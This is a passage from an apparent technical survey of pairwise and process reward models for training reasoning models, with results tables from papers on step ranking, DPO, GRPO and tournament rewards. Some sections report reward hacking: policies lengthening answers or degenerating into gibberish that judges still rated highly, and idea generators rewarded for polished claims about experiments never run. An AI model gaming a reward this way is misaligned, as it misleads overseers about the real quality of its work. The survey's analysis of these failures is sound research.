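3. They paired each good step with each bad one, which gives four comparisons, and minimised the average Bradley–Terry loss.

The same reasoning rarely leads to two different final answers, so the pairs for the last step consist of whole solutions instead. The finished model is pointwise, meaning it scores each input on its own, with scores between −1 and 1.

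For comparison, they trained an outcome model and a process model that learned to predict the Q-values by minimizing squared error. The outcome model chose among finished solutions, and the two process models guided the search. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Outcome model | Process model fitted to Q-values | Process model trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 82.6 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
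| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Olympiad Bench | 55.1 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| College Math | 55.5 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

The pair-trained model did best on every test, but it led the model fitted to Q-values by only 1.7 points on average and by a single problem on AIME. The model fitted to Q-values was 9.3 points ahead of the outcome model, which was also trained on pairs, in its case pairs of whole solutions, with the comparison loss. Scoring steps and searching with those scores therefore mattered much more than training on pairs.

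The two process models used the same architecture, training settings, problems and round of search. But the pair-trained model used only the best and worst candidates, and only when the final answers confirmed the Q-values. The other model was fitted to the Q-value of every step in its training solutions, including the doubtful ones. Some of the 1.7-point difference may come from this filtering. Fitting a model by squared error to the same selected steps would show how much.

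Comparing steps in pairs still requires decent estimates of their quality. Guan and colleagues repeated the whole procedure four times, and the first process preference model learned from searches with only eight paths per problem. With the step-writing model held fixed, it raised accuracy on MATH from 69.6 to 75.2 percent. Accuracy reached 84.1 percent with the next version, which was trained after searches with 16 paths. Guan and colleagues attribute the first version's weakness to unreliable Q-values, although a different model had also written the steps in that round.

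### Ranking the steps of one solution

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, compare the steps within a solution instead of rival next steps. They define a step's value Q as the log-odds that an ideal solver, continuing from there, reaches the correct answer. They assume that this solver, after a correct partial solution, is much more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one, and that correct partial solutions lead to correct answers more often than wrong ones do. From this they derive an order for all the steps:

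$$Q_{w_m} < \dots < Q_{w_1} \ll Q_0 < Q_{c_1} < \dots < Q_{c_k}.$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the correct steps in order, $w_1$ to $w_m$ are the wrong ones, and $Q_0$ is the value before any step. Values rise along the correct steps because each one leaves fewer chances to make a mistake. If a solver gets each remaining step right 90 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of success is 73 percent with three steps left, 81 percent with two and 90 percent with one. Values fall along the wrong steps as fewer chances to recover remain.

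To check this, Li and Li used Llama 3.1 70B in place of the ideal solver. They took 256 solutions and used the model to generate 32 completions from each step. Success rates were generally above 50 percent after correct steps and below 15 percent after wrong ones, a gap large enough to usually detect with only eight completions.

Their loss trains the reward model to reproduce most of this order:

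$$-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|} \log \frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t} e^{Q_{c_q}} + \sum_{w \in W} e^{Q_w + \zeta}}.$$

C is the set of correct steps, W is the set of wrong ones, and $c_0$ is the starting point. Each fraction is the probability that a correct step ranks above all the earlier correct steps and all the wrong ones. The margin ζ is added to the Q-value of each wrong step, so the model has to place wrong steps far below correct ones. With only one correct and one wrong step, the fraction becomes $\sigma(Q_c - Q_w - \zeta)$, the same form as in the margin loss that Meta used for Llama 2. The loss ignores the order among wrong steps because the training data marks every step after the first error as wrong without checking it. Ranking those steps as well made the results worse.

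Li and Li also fix $Q_0$ at 0, which gives every solution to a problem the same reference point. An ordinary comparison loss would not supply one, but they need it because they rate each solution by its lowest-scoring step and then compare those ratings across solutions.

All the reward models in the next table started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and learned from Math-Shepherd, a dataset with automatically generated step labels. For each problem in MATH500, each reward model selected the solution it rated highest out of 128, and the columns show which model wrote the solutions. The version without a margin comes from a separate experiment that used about 89 percent of the data.

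| Reward model | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 24.4% | 18.4% | 37.4% |
| Outcome model | 38.2% | 28.2% | 43.2% |
| Step-by-step classifier | 42.0% | 37.0% | 39.8% |
| Ranking, no margin | 36.4% | 28.0% | 46.6% |
| Ranking, margin of 2 | 41.2% | 35.0% | 51.4% |
| Ranking, margin of 4 | 44.6% | 39.0% | 47.8% |

Li and Li emphasise the improvement with Llama 3 70B, from 39.8 percent with the classifier to 51.4 percent with a margin of 2. That is the most favourable case. With the other two solvers, a margin of 2 did slightly worse than the classifier. A margin of 4 beat the classifier with all three solvers, by 2.0 to 8.0 points. Part of the large gap with Llama comes from the classifier's score falling from 43.6 percent when choosing among 8 solutions to 39.8 percent among 128.

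Without a margin, the ranking loss did worse than classification with two of the three solvers, by 5.6 and 9.0 points. It became consistently better only when it also specified that wrong steps are much worse than correct ones. A plain ordering lacks the sharp separation between correct and wrong steps that right-or-wrong labels provide.

Li and Li's classifier and ranking models learned from the same labels, so this is a cleaner comparison of losses than the one in *rStar-Math*. But it tests ranking against right-or-wrong classification, not against fitting noisy values. They also trained one model by squared error on values from a tree search. It usually did much worse than the classifier, but those values came from a different labelling procedure, so the loss may not be the cause. Math-Shepherd's labels are also imperfect, because this kind of labelling counts a step as correct if even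 one of several completions succeeds. With eight completions, a step with a 10 percent success rate would be labelled correct 57 percent of the time.

One of their examples shows how the margin affects the scores. A solution to the equation $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$ has a sign error in its fourth step. At that step, the classifier's estimate of success fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while the ranking model's fell from 0.48 to 0.004. The ranking model located the error far more clearly, but its score of 0.48 for a correct step shouldn't be read as a real probability.

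### Steps with different histories

A search that keeps several partial solutions has to compare steps that come after different reasoning. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, had trouble with this when they relied on pairs alone. They used tree search on 15,000 problems to find partial solutions with two different next steps, and preferred the step with the higher Q-value. They then trained a language model on these pairs with DPO. Alongside it, they trained a value model on the pairs, with a margin, and on the Q-values themselves, with squared error.

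When the search kept three partial solutions at a time, the full value model helped the system solve 67.2 percent of MATH problems. Without the squared-error part, accuracy fell to 56.7 percent, below the 59.5 percent that the full system achieved without search. Chen and colleagues explain that pairs teach the value model to rank steps that share a history, but not steps with different histories. As with other comparison-trained rewards, the pairs leave an arbitrary constant in the scores, but here the constant can differ from one partial solution to the next. The Q-values, though noisy, set that constant. Removing the pairs and keeping the squared error also lowered accuracy, so the value model benefited from both kinds of information.

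Step pairs were also better than whole-solution pairs for training the language model itself. DPO on whole solutions scored 57.1 percent on MATH and 28.3 percent on a set of university course problems, while DPO on steps scored 58.3 and 32.1 percent. Adding a term that keeps the language model's preferences in line with the value model's raised the step-level scores to 59.5 and 34.2 percent. A rejected solution may contain many good steps before its first error, and a pair of steps shows where the reasoning went wrong. According to *PRPO* (2026), an early step-level method applied DPO at the first wrong step.

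### A model that compares its own steps

The Q-values in these experiments depend on an answer key. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead have a model judge its own steps, then train it on those judgments. In earlier work, models scored their own complete answers, which helped with ordinary instructions but not with mathematics.

The choice of comparisons was based partly on a small test with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o compared two possible steps, its consistency was 0.84 and its agreement with people was 0.88. When it scored whole solutions, the figures were 0.72 and 0.32. But the test changed both what GPT-4o judged and how it judged it, so it doesn't show which change mattered. Scoring single steps and comparing whole solutions as well would have shown this. The agreement figures also may not be directly comparable, because a random choice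 between two steps matches a person's choice half the time, while a random score on a five-point scale matches a person's only a fifth of the time.

Training began with about 29,000 worked solutions, which OpenAI's o1 had divided into steps, and about 4,200 examples of step comparisons with written explanations. To build the comparisons, Zhang and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to find good and bad candidates for the same step. They had o1 judge each pair in both orders, and kept the pairs where o1 was consistent and agreed with the reward model. The model then repeated this loop three times:

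1. It writes six candidates for the next step of a problem.
2. It compares the candidates in pairs and counts each one's wins.
3. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step, and the best and worst candidates become a training pair. If all six have the same number of wins, the search discards the previous step and backs up.
4. When the solutions are finished, DPO trains the model on the collected pairs.

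The loop used 400 problems the first time, then 800, then 1,200. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| | Before the loop | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, comparing steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 7B model, scoring whole answers | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 72B model, comparing steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |
| 72B model, scoring whole answers | 57.1% | 55.8% |

Most of the contrast for the 72B model comes from two small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, but each counts as much in the average as tests with hundreds or thousands of problems. The step-comparing model solved three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems than before, which accounts for about four-fifths of its gain. The whole-answer model solved one fewer AIME problem and two fewer AMC problems, which accounts for its entire decline. On MATH, comparing steps raised accuracy from 75.6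 to 76.6 percent, and scoring whole answers lowered it from 76.4 to 76.1 percent. As in the GPT-4o test, these results combine the effect of judging steps instead of whole answers with the effect of comparing instead of scoring.

The 72B model chose the better step in 95.6 percent of 500 test pairs both before and after the loop. These pairs were easy, since o1 and the process reward model had already agreed on them.

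A loop like this can amplify the model's preferences, because no answer key corrects them. Over the three rounds, the average number of steps in the 72B model's solutions to MATH problems fell from 8.4 to 5.5, while the average length of a step grew by more than half. Zhang and colleagues link this partly to the model's preferences as a judge. A longer step may deserve to win a comparison because it gets further towards the answer, but the model may also favour length itself. The total length of a solution changed little, so the loop may have taught the model to divide about the same amount of text into fewer steps.

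### What a step's value should measure

A step can have a high success rate without making any progress. Suppose one step raises the chance of a correct answer from 20 to 80 percent, and the next only restates it. Both steps have a value of 0.8, but the first made progress of 0.6 and the second made none. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* describes Process Advantage Verifiers, a method that adds a reward for progress to the usual success rate and measures that progress with a second model.

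Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, measure progress from the beginning of the problem. They define the gain of a partial solution as

$$g(x,p) = q(x,p) - q(x,\varnothing),$$

where q(x,p) is a solver's success rate on problem x after reading the partial solution p, and q(x,∅) is its success rate without help. If one partial solution raises success from 80 to 82 percent on an easy problem and another raises it from 5 to 40 percent on a hard one, the first has the higher value and the second has the higher gain. Zhou and colleagues argue that correctness is also only an indirect guide. A correct step can leave the hard part untouched, and an incomplete one can contain the key idea.

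The researchers estimated gains with six small "student" models, each of which finished every partial solution eight times. A single completion changes a student's success rate by 1/8, so they treated small differences as ties and trained the reward model to give tied solutions equal scores. They discarded another 3.7 percent of pairs because the students' results conflicted. When they paired partial solutions from different attempts, they required the lengths to be within 5 percent of each other, which keeps the reward model from using length as a shortcut.

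Subtracting a student's unaided success rate to calculate gain makes almost no difference to these pairs. Both partial solutions belong to the same problem, so the same rate is subtracted from both and cancels, except that it affects how much weight each student gets in the average. The same cancellation occurs for progress when two rival steps continue the same partial solution. If the new reward model works better than earlier ones, the improvement is more likely due to the variety of students, the ties and the matched lengths than to the definition of gain.

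It did work better in search. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 when the search considered 4 or 100 candidates at each stage.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B: 4, 100 | Llama 3.1 8B: 4, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step classifier | 66.4%, 69.2% | 43.2%, 23.0% |
| Li and Li's ranking method | 65.6%, 66.0% | 42.8%, 53.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues' model | 71.8%, 78.0% | 57.4%, 73.6% |

With Llama, the classifier's accuracy almost halved as the search grew, probably because more candidates gave it more chances to overrate a bad one. But the classifier did slightly better than Li and Li's ranking method in three of the four pairs of results, so ranking steps is not reliably better than classifying them. The two methods were trained on different data, so this comparison is less controlled than Li and Li's own.

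Ranking didn't prevent length bias either. Zhou and colleagues trained a language model with reinforcement learning, using only step rewards. When the rewards came from the classifier or from Li and Li's method, the language model wrote longer responses that earned high rewards, but its accuracy fell. Training with Zhou and colleagues' own reward model remained stable.

Their students also disagreed about which partial solutions were useful, especially when the students differed greatly in ability. A detailed explanation may help only a weak solver, while a compressed argument may help only a strong one. Zhou and colleagues trained two reward models, one giving most weight to the weak students and the other to the strong ones. The first worked better with Llama 3.1 8B and the second with the stronger Qwen2.5-32B. So even with unlimited completions, which of two steps is better can depend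 on which model has to finish the solution.

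## Training reasoning models with relative rewards

Scoring one step of a solution takes many sampled completions, but developers can label a whole solution by checking its answer against an answer key. They can then pair correct solutions with incorrect ones and train a language model on the pairs without collecting human preferences.

### Pairs from an answer key

By 2024, repeated rounds of DPO had improved chatbots but had made them little better at mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) described a version that improved Llama 2 70B's mathematics using only the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to every problem. The researchers checked the final answers and made ten pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They trained the model on these pairs, then used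 the new model to write the next round's solutions.

Their loss adds a term to DPO:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the correct solution, $|y_w|$ is its length, and α is the weight of the new term, set to 1 in these experiments. The term pushes the model to make the correct solution more likely. DPO alone doesn't require this, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two solutions' rewards. If the log-probability of the correct solution falls by 10 during training and that of the wrong one falls by 40, then with β at 0.1, as in these experiments, the gap in rewards grows from 0 to 3 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05. Yet the correct solution has become about 22,000 times less likely.

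The researchers saw correct solutions become less likely when they trained without the extra term, and accuracy suffered.

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| Imitating the model's own correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO without the extra term, one round | 61.8% |
| DPO with the extra term, one round | 73.1% |
| DPO with the extra term, four rounds | 81.6% |

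Training the model to imitate correct solutions before running ordinary DPO didn't help either, and accuracy reached 60.3 percent. The imitation training made incorrect solutions more likely too, probably because they share so much text with the correct ones. A second round with newly generated solutions raised accuracy to 78.0 percent, while doubling the pairs in the first round gave only 74.8 percent. The fourth round added half a percentage point.

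Pang and colleagues matched correct and incorrect solutions more or less arbitrarily. In *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) matched them by similarity. For each wrong solution, they found the correct ones that differed from it by the fewest edits and lined up the tokens each shared with it. The model gives a shared token a probability in each solution, and they scored the token by dividing the lower probability by the higher. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 score 0.5, and equal probabilities score 1. They added up these scores, divided by the length of the wrong solution, and paired the wrong solution with the correct one that had the highest result.

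They present this score as a measure of the reasoning's internal logic, but it doesn't measure whether one step follows from another. It is highest when two solutions share most of their wording, and the benefit may come from that similarity. If a right and a wrong solution are almost identical, the difference between them is probably the error, and length or style can't explain why one won the comparison.

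After two rounds, Llama 3 8B solved 33.2 percent of MATH-500 with this method and 30.6 percent with Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization. Mathstral 7B solved 61.8 and 58.4 percent. The stronger Qwen2.5-7B solved 78.0 and 77.6 percent, a difference of two problems.

### Automatic checks and group averages

A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the answer key, a program passes its tests, or a proof passes a machine checker. The check applies the same rule to every solution, so there are no differences between lenient and strict raters for a comparison to cancel. A pass also means the same thing on every problem, so it provides the absolute score that comparisons lack. The check can still be wrong. An answer key accepts a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning, and a set of tests passes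 a buggy program if none of them triggers the bug. Comparing solutions in pairs wouldn't fix this, because the faulty solution would win its comparisons too.

With a reliable check, a developer can skip the pairs and use the result directly as the reward. A widely used algorithm for this is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a model called DeepSeekMath. The language model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution gets a reward R. The algorithm then calculates each solution's advantage:

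$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. PPO, which was used to train InstructGPT, usually needs a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

Suppose the model writes four solutions and the first and last are correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Adding 3 to every reward raises the average by 3 and leaves the advantages unchanged. If all four solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A rare success gets a large advantage. For example, one correct solution among eight gets +2.6, and each of the wrong ones gets −0.4.

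Subtracting an average amounts to comparing each reward with all the others. *Range-GRPO* (2026) gives the identity, which holds before the division by the standard deviation:

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(R_i - R_j),$$

where G is the size of the group. In the example, the first solution leads the four solutions (itself included) by 0, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. But no judge has compared anything. The subtraction can't change the order of the rewards, create a cycle or correct a mistaken reward. A learned preference is a judgment about two answers, and it can be right or wrong in ways that the separate scores were not.

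GRPO's subtraction also removes any constant leniency in a judge model's scores, so a pairwise judge needs some other advantage to justify its cost.

### What each answer competes against

The most plausible reason to compare answers instead of scoring them is that scores bunch together. Suppose a judge model gives four essays 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's tiny standard deviation, so the advantages become −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, and a 0.02 spread in scores produces a full-sized update. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers repeatedly and found that a single answer's scores varied about as much as the scores of different answers in its group, so much of what GRPO amplified was noise.

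Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer, but a pairwise reward model compares two answers, so the developer has to choose what each new answer is compared with. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed reference answer for each prompt. The reward is the model's estimate of the probability that the new answer beats the reference, averaged over both orders of presentation. The ByteDance team tested this method against standard PPO with a pointwise reward model, using an in-house model with 70 billion parameters.

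The average score on internal tests rose from 50.9 with standard PPO to 52.3 with the pairwise method. On public tests, scores rose from 52.1 to 55.1 on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and from 84.3 to 86.7 on an instruction-following test, but fell from 47.4 to 45.9 on LiveCodeBench.

When the reward is an answer's probability of beating a reference answer, it rises more slowly as the answer's lead grows. Moving from level with the reference to 1 point ahead raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, while moving from 3 points ahead to 4 adds only 0.03. Xu and colleagues credit this with reducing reward hacking, in which a language model exploits flaws in its reward model instead of improving. But a pointwise reward model would have the same property if developers passed the difference between the answer's score and the reference's through the same sigmoid, so the experiment doesn't show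 how much of the reduction came from reading the answers together.

The choice of reference made a surprising difference. In tests on a smaller model, the team sampled several answers to each prompt and used a pointwise reward model to pick the reference. Using the best of 30 gave an overall score of 41.7, the worst of five gave 40.1, and a single random answer gave only 39.2. The team explains that single samples vary widely in quality, so a 60 percent chance of beating the reference means something different on each prompt. Because answers were scored relative to the references, uneven references brought back the problem of inconsistent scoring.

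*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba project on creative writing, raises a different objection to fixed references. As a model improves, nearly all its answers soon beat them. *Writing-Zero* instead picks one answer at random from the current group as the reference. Answers that beat it get +1 and the rest get −1. If the reference is unusually good or bad, almost every reward is the same, so the method discards such groups. In a group of 16, for example, it discards a 13–3 split and keeps a 12–4 split.

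The baseline was GRPO with a pointwise reward model. The table shows scores for Qwen3-32B-Base, which had no earlier training on examples of good answers.

| Training | Alibaba's writing test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Pointwise rewards | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Pairwise rewards | 3.84 | 8.29 |

The pointwise-trained model's better result on WritingBench is misleading, because some of its answers had degenerated into gibberish that the benchmark's judge still rated highly. The model also wrote about seven times as much text explaining how well its answers met the request.

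The two systems differed in so many ways that the result can't be attributed to the comparison format alone. The pairwise reward model wrote a critique before scoring the two answers, was trained on about 10,000 writing pairs where the pointwise model used 200,000 general ones, and gave rewards of only +1 or −1. It was also less accurate, agreeing with 57.5 percent of the labels on one set of writing comparisons, against 64.7 percent for the pointwise model. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was evidently a poor guide to how well each reward model would hold up in training.

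The gap between the two methods was smaller when both started from a model that already wrote well. People compared 166 pairs of answers and called 120 of them equal. They preferred the pairwise-trained model in 28 pairs and the pointwise-trained one in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Tournaments during training

Comparing each answer with a single random opponent gives a coarse reward, and comparing every pair takes a lot of compute. Knockouts and similar tournaments reduce the compute needed to select a finished answer. They can also reduce it in training, where the developer needs a rank for every answer instead of just a winner.

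*ArenaRL* tests several designs on agents that plan trips. In the one Zhang and colleagues prefer, the model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, and a judge compares each of the other answers with it. The results seed a knockout so that two strong answers are unlikely to meet in the first round. The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0. For each design, the table gives the number of comparisons for a group of eight answers and the trained model's win rate against answers from stronger models. Before reinforcement learning, the win rate was 16.4 percent.

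| Design | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer against one reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half as many comparisons. In the main experiment it reached 41.8 percent, while GRPO with pointwise scores reached 16.4 percent. This was not a fair test of pointwise scoring, because the pairwise judge read each agent's reasoning and tool calls, while the pointwise judge read only the final answer. The writing tasks, where the knockout averaged 80.3 and pointwise GRPO 73.6, are more informative because they involve no tool calls and the benchmarks' judges score answers instead of comparing them.

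Ranking prevents scores from bunching, but it does so even when the answers are equally good. With a verifiable reward, four wrong solutions to a mathematics problem all score the same and produce no update under GRPO. If a judge ranks four equally bad or equally good essays, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages run from +1.3 to −1.3.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, ran a better-matched test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports and changed only how the judge's feedback became a reward, keeping the data, judge model and number of training steps the same. In their tournaments, a report earns a point for each round it survives, and the tournament may run several times with new draws. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench after one and two passes through the training data.

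| Reward | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores on several criteria, combined | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores on several criteria, each standardised within the group | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over every pair | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten designs | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, best of ten designs | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The paper emphasises the best tournament, which finished 4.4 points ahead of the best pointwise method. But the researchers picked it from ten designs by its test score, and most results come from a single training run. One design fell from 52.3 to 47.8 between the two passes. Comparisons had a clear early lead, but better use of the ratings nearly closed it. The average tournament was only about a point ahead of the best pointwise method, which standardises each criterion separately so that a criterion with closely grouped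 scores still counts.

Training was also much faster with pointwise rewards. It took about 11 hours, compared with 68 for three tournaments per group and 89 for comparing every pair. Even a single tournament per group took 60 hours, although it needed only seven judge calls per group and pointwise scoring needed eight. This is probably because each tournament call covers two long reports and each round has to wait for the previous one.

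Tournament rewards also make it hard to tell whether training is working. A report's reward depends on how it compares with the other reports in its group, so the rewards look much the same whether the whole group is improving or getting worse. Yang and colleagues had to rely on a separate benchmark to measure progress.

### Reward models that reason before judging

Many recent pairwise judges write an analysis before naming a winner, and developers can train them with GRPO too. The judge writes several analyses of the same two answers, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. The reward can be computed automatically, but it only measures agreement with a person's choice, so the judge can still learn that person's preference for confident answers.

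The reward also doesn't depend on the analysis. A judge that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time, and when it is, training reinforces whatever analysis it wrote. This produces judges that give correct verdicts with reasoning that doesn't support them, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* documents.

A reward bonus meant to correct a judge's preference for the first or second answer can have no effect under GRPO. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a bonus that doubled the reward for correct verdicts when the judge was usually right in both orders. The bonus applied to every correct verdict in a group, so rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 became 2, 0, 0 and 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so both sets produced the same advantages and the bonus did not train the judge to be more consistent.

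Reasoning seems to make judges more accurate. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang and colleagues also trained a pairwise reward model that reasons. It scored 85.7 percent on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2 percent for their pairwise model without reasoning. Accuracy rose from 81.1 to 89.8 percent on mathematics but only from 74.8 to 76.0 percent on ordinary chat, so reasoning helped most where the judge could work out which answer was right.

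The reasoning version also had the advantage of learning from a further 1.5 million unlabelled pairs and from explanations written by a larger model. The larger model already had the result of each comparison when it wrote the explanations, so they may be justifications after the fact.

Comparisons take even more computation when the judge writes an analysis of every pair. *IRPM* (2026) therefore uses pairs to train a pointwise reasoning judge, which needs only one answer at a time once trained. During training, the judge writes several assessments of the chosen answer and several of the rejected one, and its reward depends on how the two groups of scores compare.

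Preference pairs can also supply criteria for scoring reasoning. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to list what made the better answer in each pair better. A judge model then rated the reasoning behind a new answer against this checklist. The language model received a bonus only if its reasoning scored higher than the quality of its final answer would predict. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, five small models trained with the bonus had win rates 8 to 11 percentage points above their loss rates against versions trained the same way without it. These results may reflect GPT-4.1's biases, but the method shows that pairwise data can be used to produce a pointwise reward.

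### Winning without being right

Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever the judge rewards, so a judge's content bias is more serious in training than in a one-off ranking. Research ideas are a good example, because nobody can quickly check whether an idea will work. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a judge on the titles and abstracts of pairs of papers, with the more cited paper as the winner. The judge then acts as the reward model for a second model that proposes ideas. Citations are plentiful and reflect the opinions of many researchers, but they favour fashionable topics, and a model can learn to make an idea sound fashionable.

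*TIGER* (2026), which trains models to match one researcher's preferences, warns that the models may earn high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims about experiments that nobody ran. Its remedy is to rewrite ideas in neutral language and add separate quality checks. Rewriting addresses style, but it can't show whether an experiment was run.

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to grade than problems with a numerical answer, because the conclusion is usually given and the grader has to assess the argument. A formal proof checker can verify a proof if someone translates it into the checker's language. Otherwise a judge model has to read it. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that such judges' accuracy varied widely with the wording of their instructions. Reinforcement learning improved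 them, but the paper suggests that they mostly got better at spotting faults of style, such as missing justifications, rather than at following the mathematics. A model trained to satisfy such a judge could learn to write proofs that only look complete.

*Tournament-GRPO* acknowledges a related limit. A tournament rewards the best report in the group without identifying its factual errors, so if every report contains the same false claim, none loses reward for it. The paper suggests adding fact-checking, which amounts to using an automatic or separate check wherever one exists and leaving the rest to the judge.

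### What developers have disclosed

The ByteDance and Alibaba papers show that large companies have trained models with pairwise rewards, but not that they used the same methods for their products. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a released model. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The tasks included programming, mathematics and science, where automatic checks are often possible, and professional knowledge work, where they are harder to build. Reflection AI reports that the model was still improving as the company added computation.

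OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published full details of how they calculate rewards for their current models. They very probably use automatic checks for mathematics and code. They haven't disclosed how much of the remaining reward comes from ratings, comparisons or written criteria, or whether their judges evaluate answers one at a time or in pairs.
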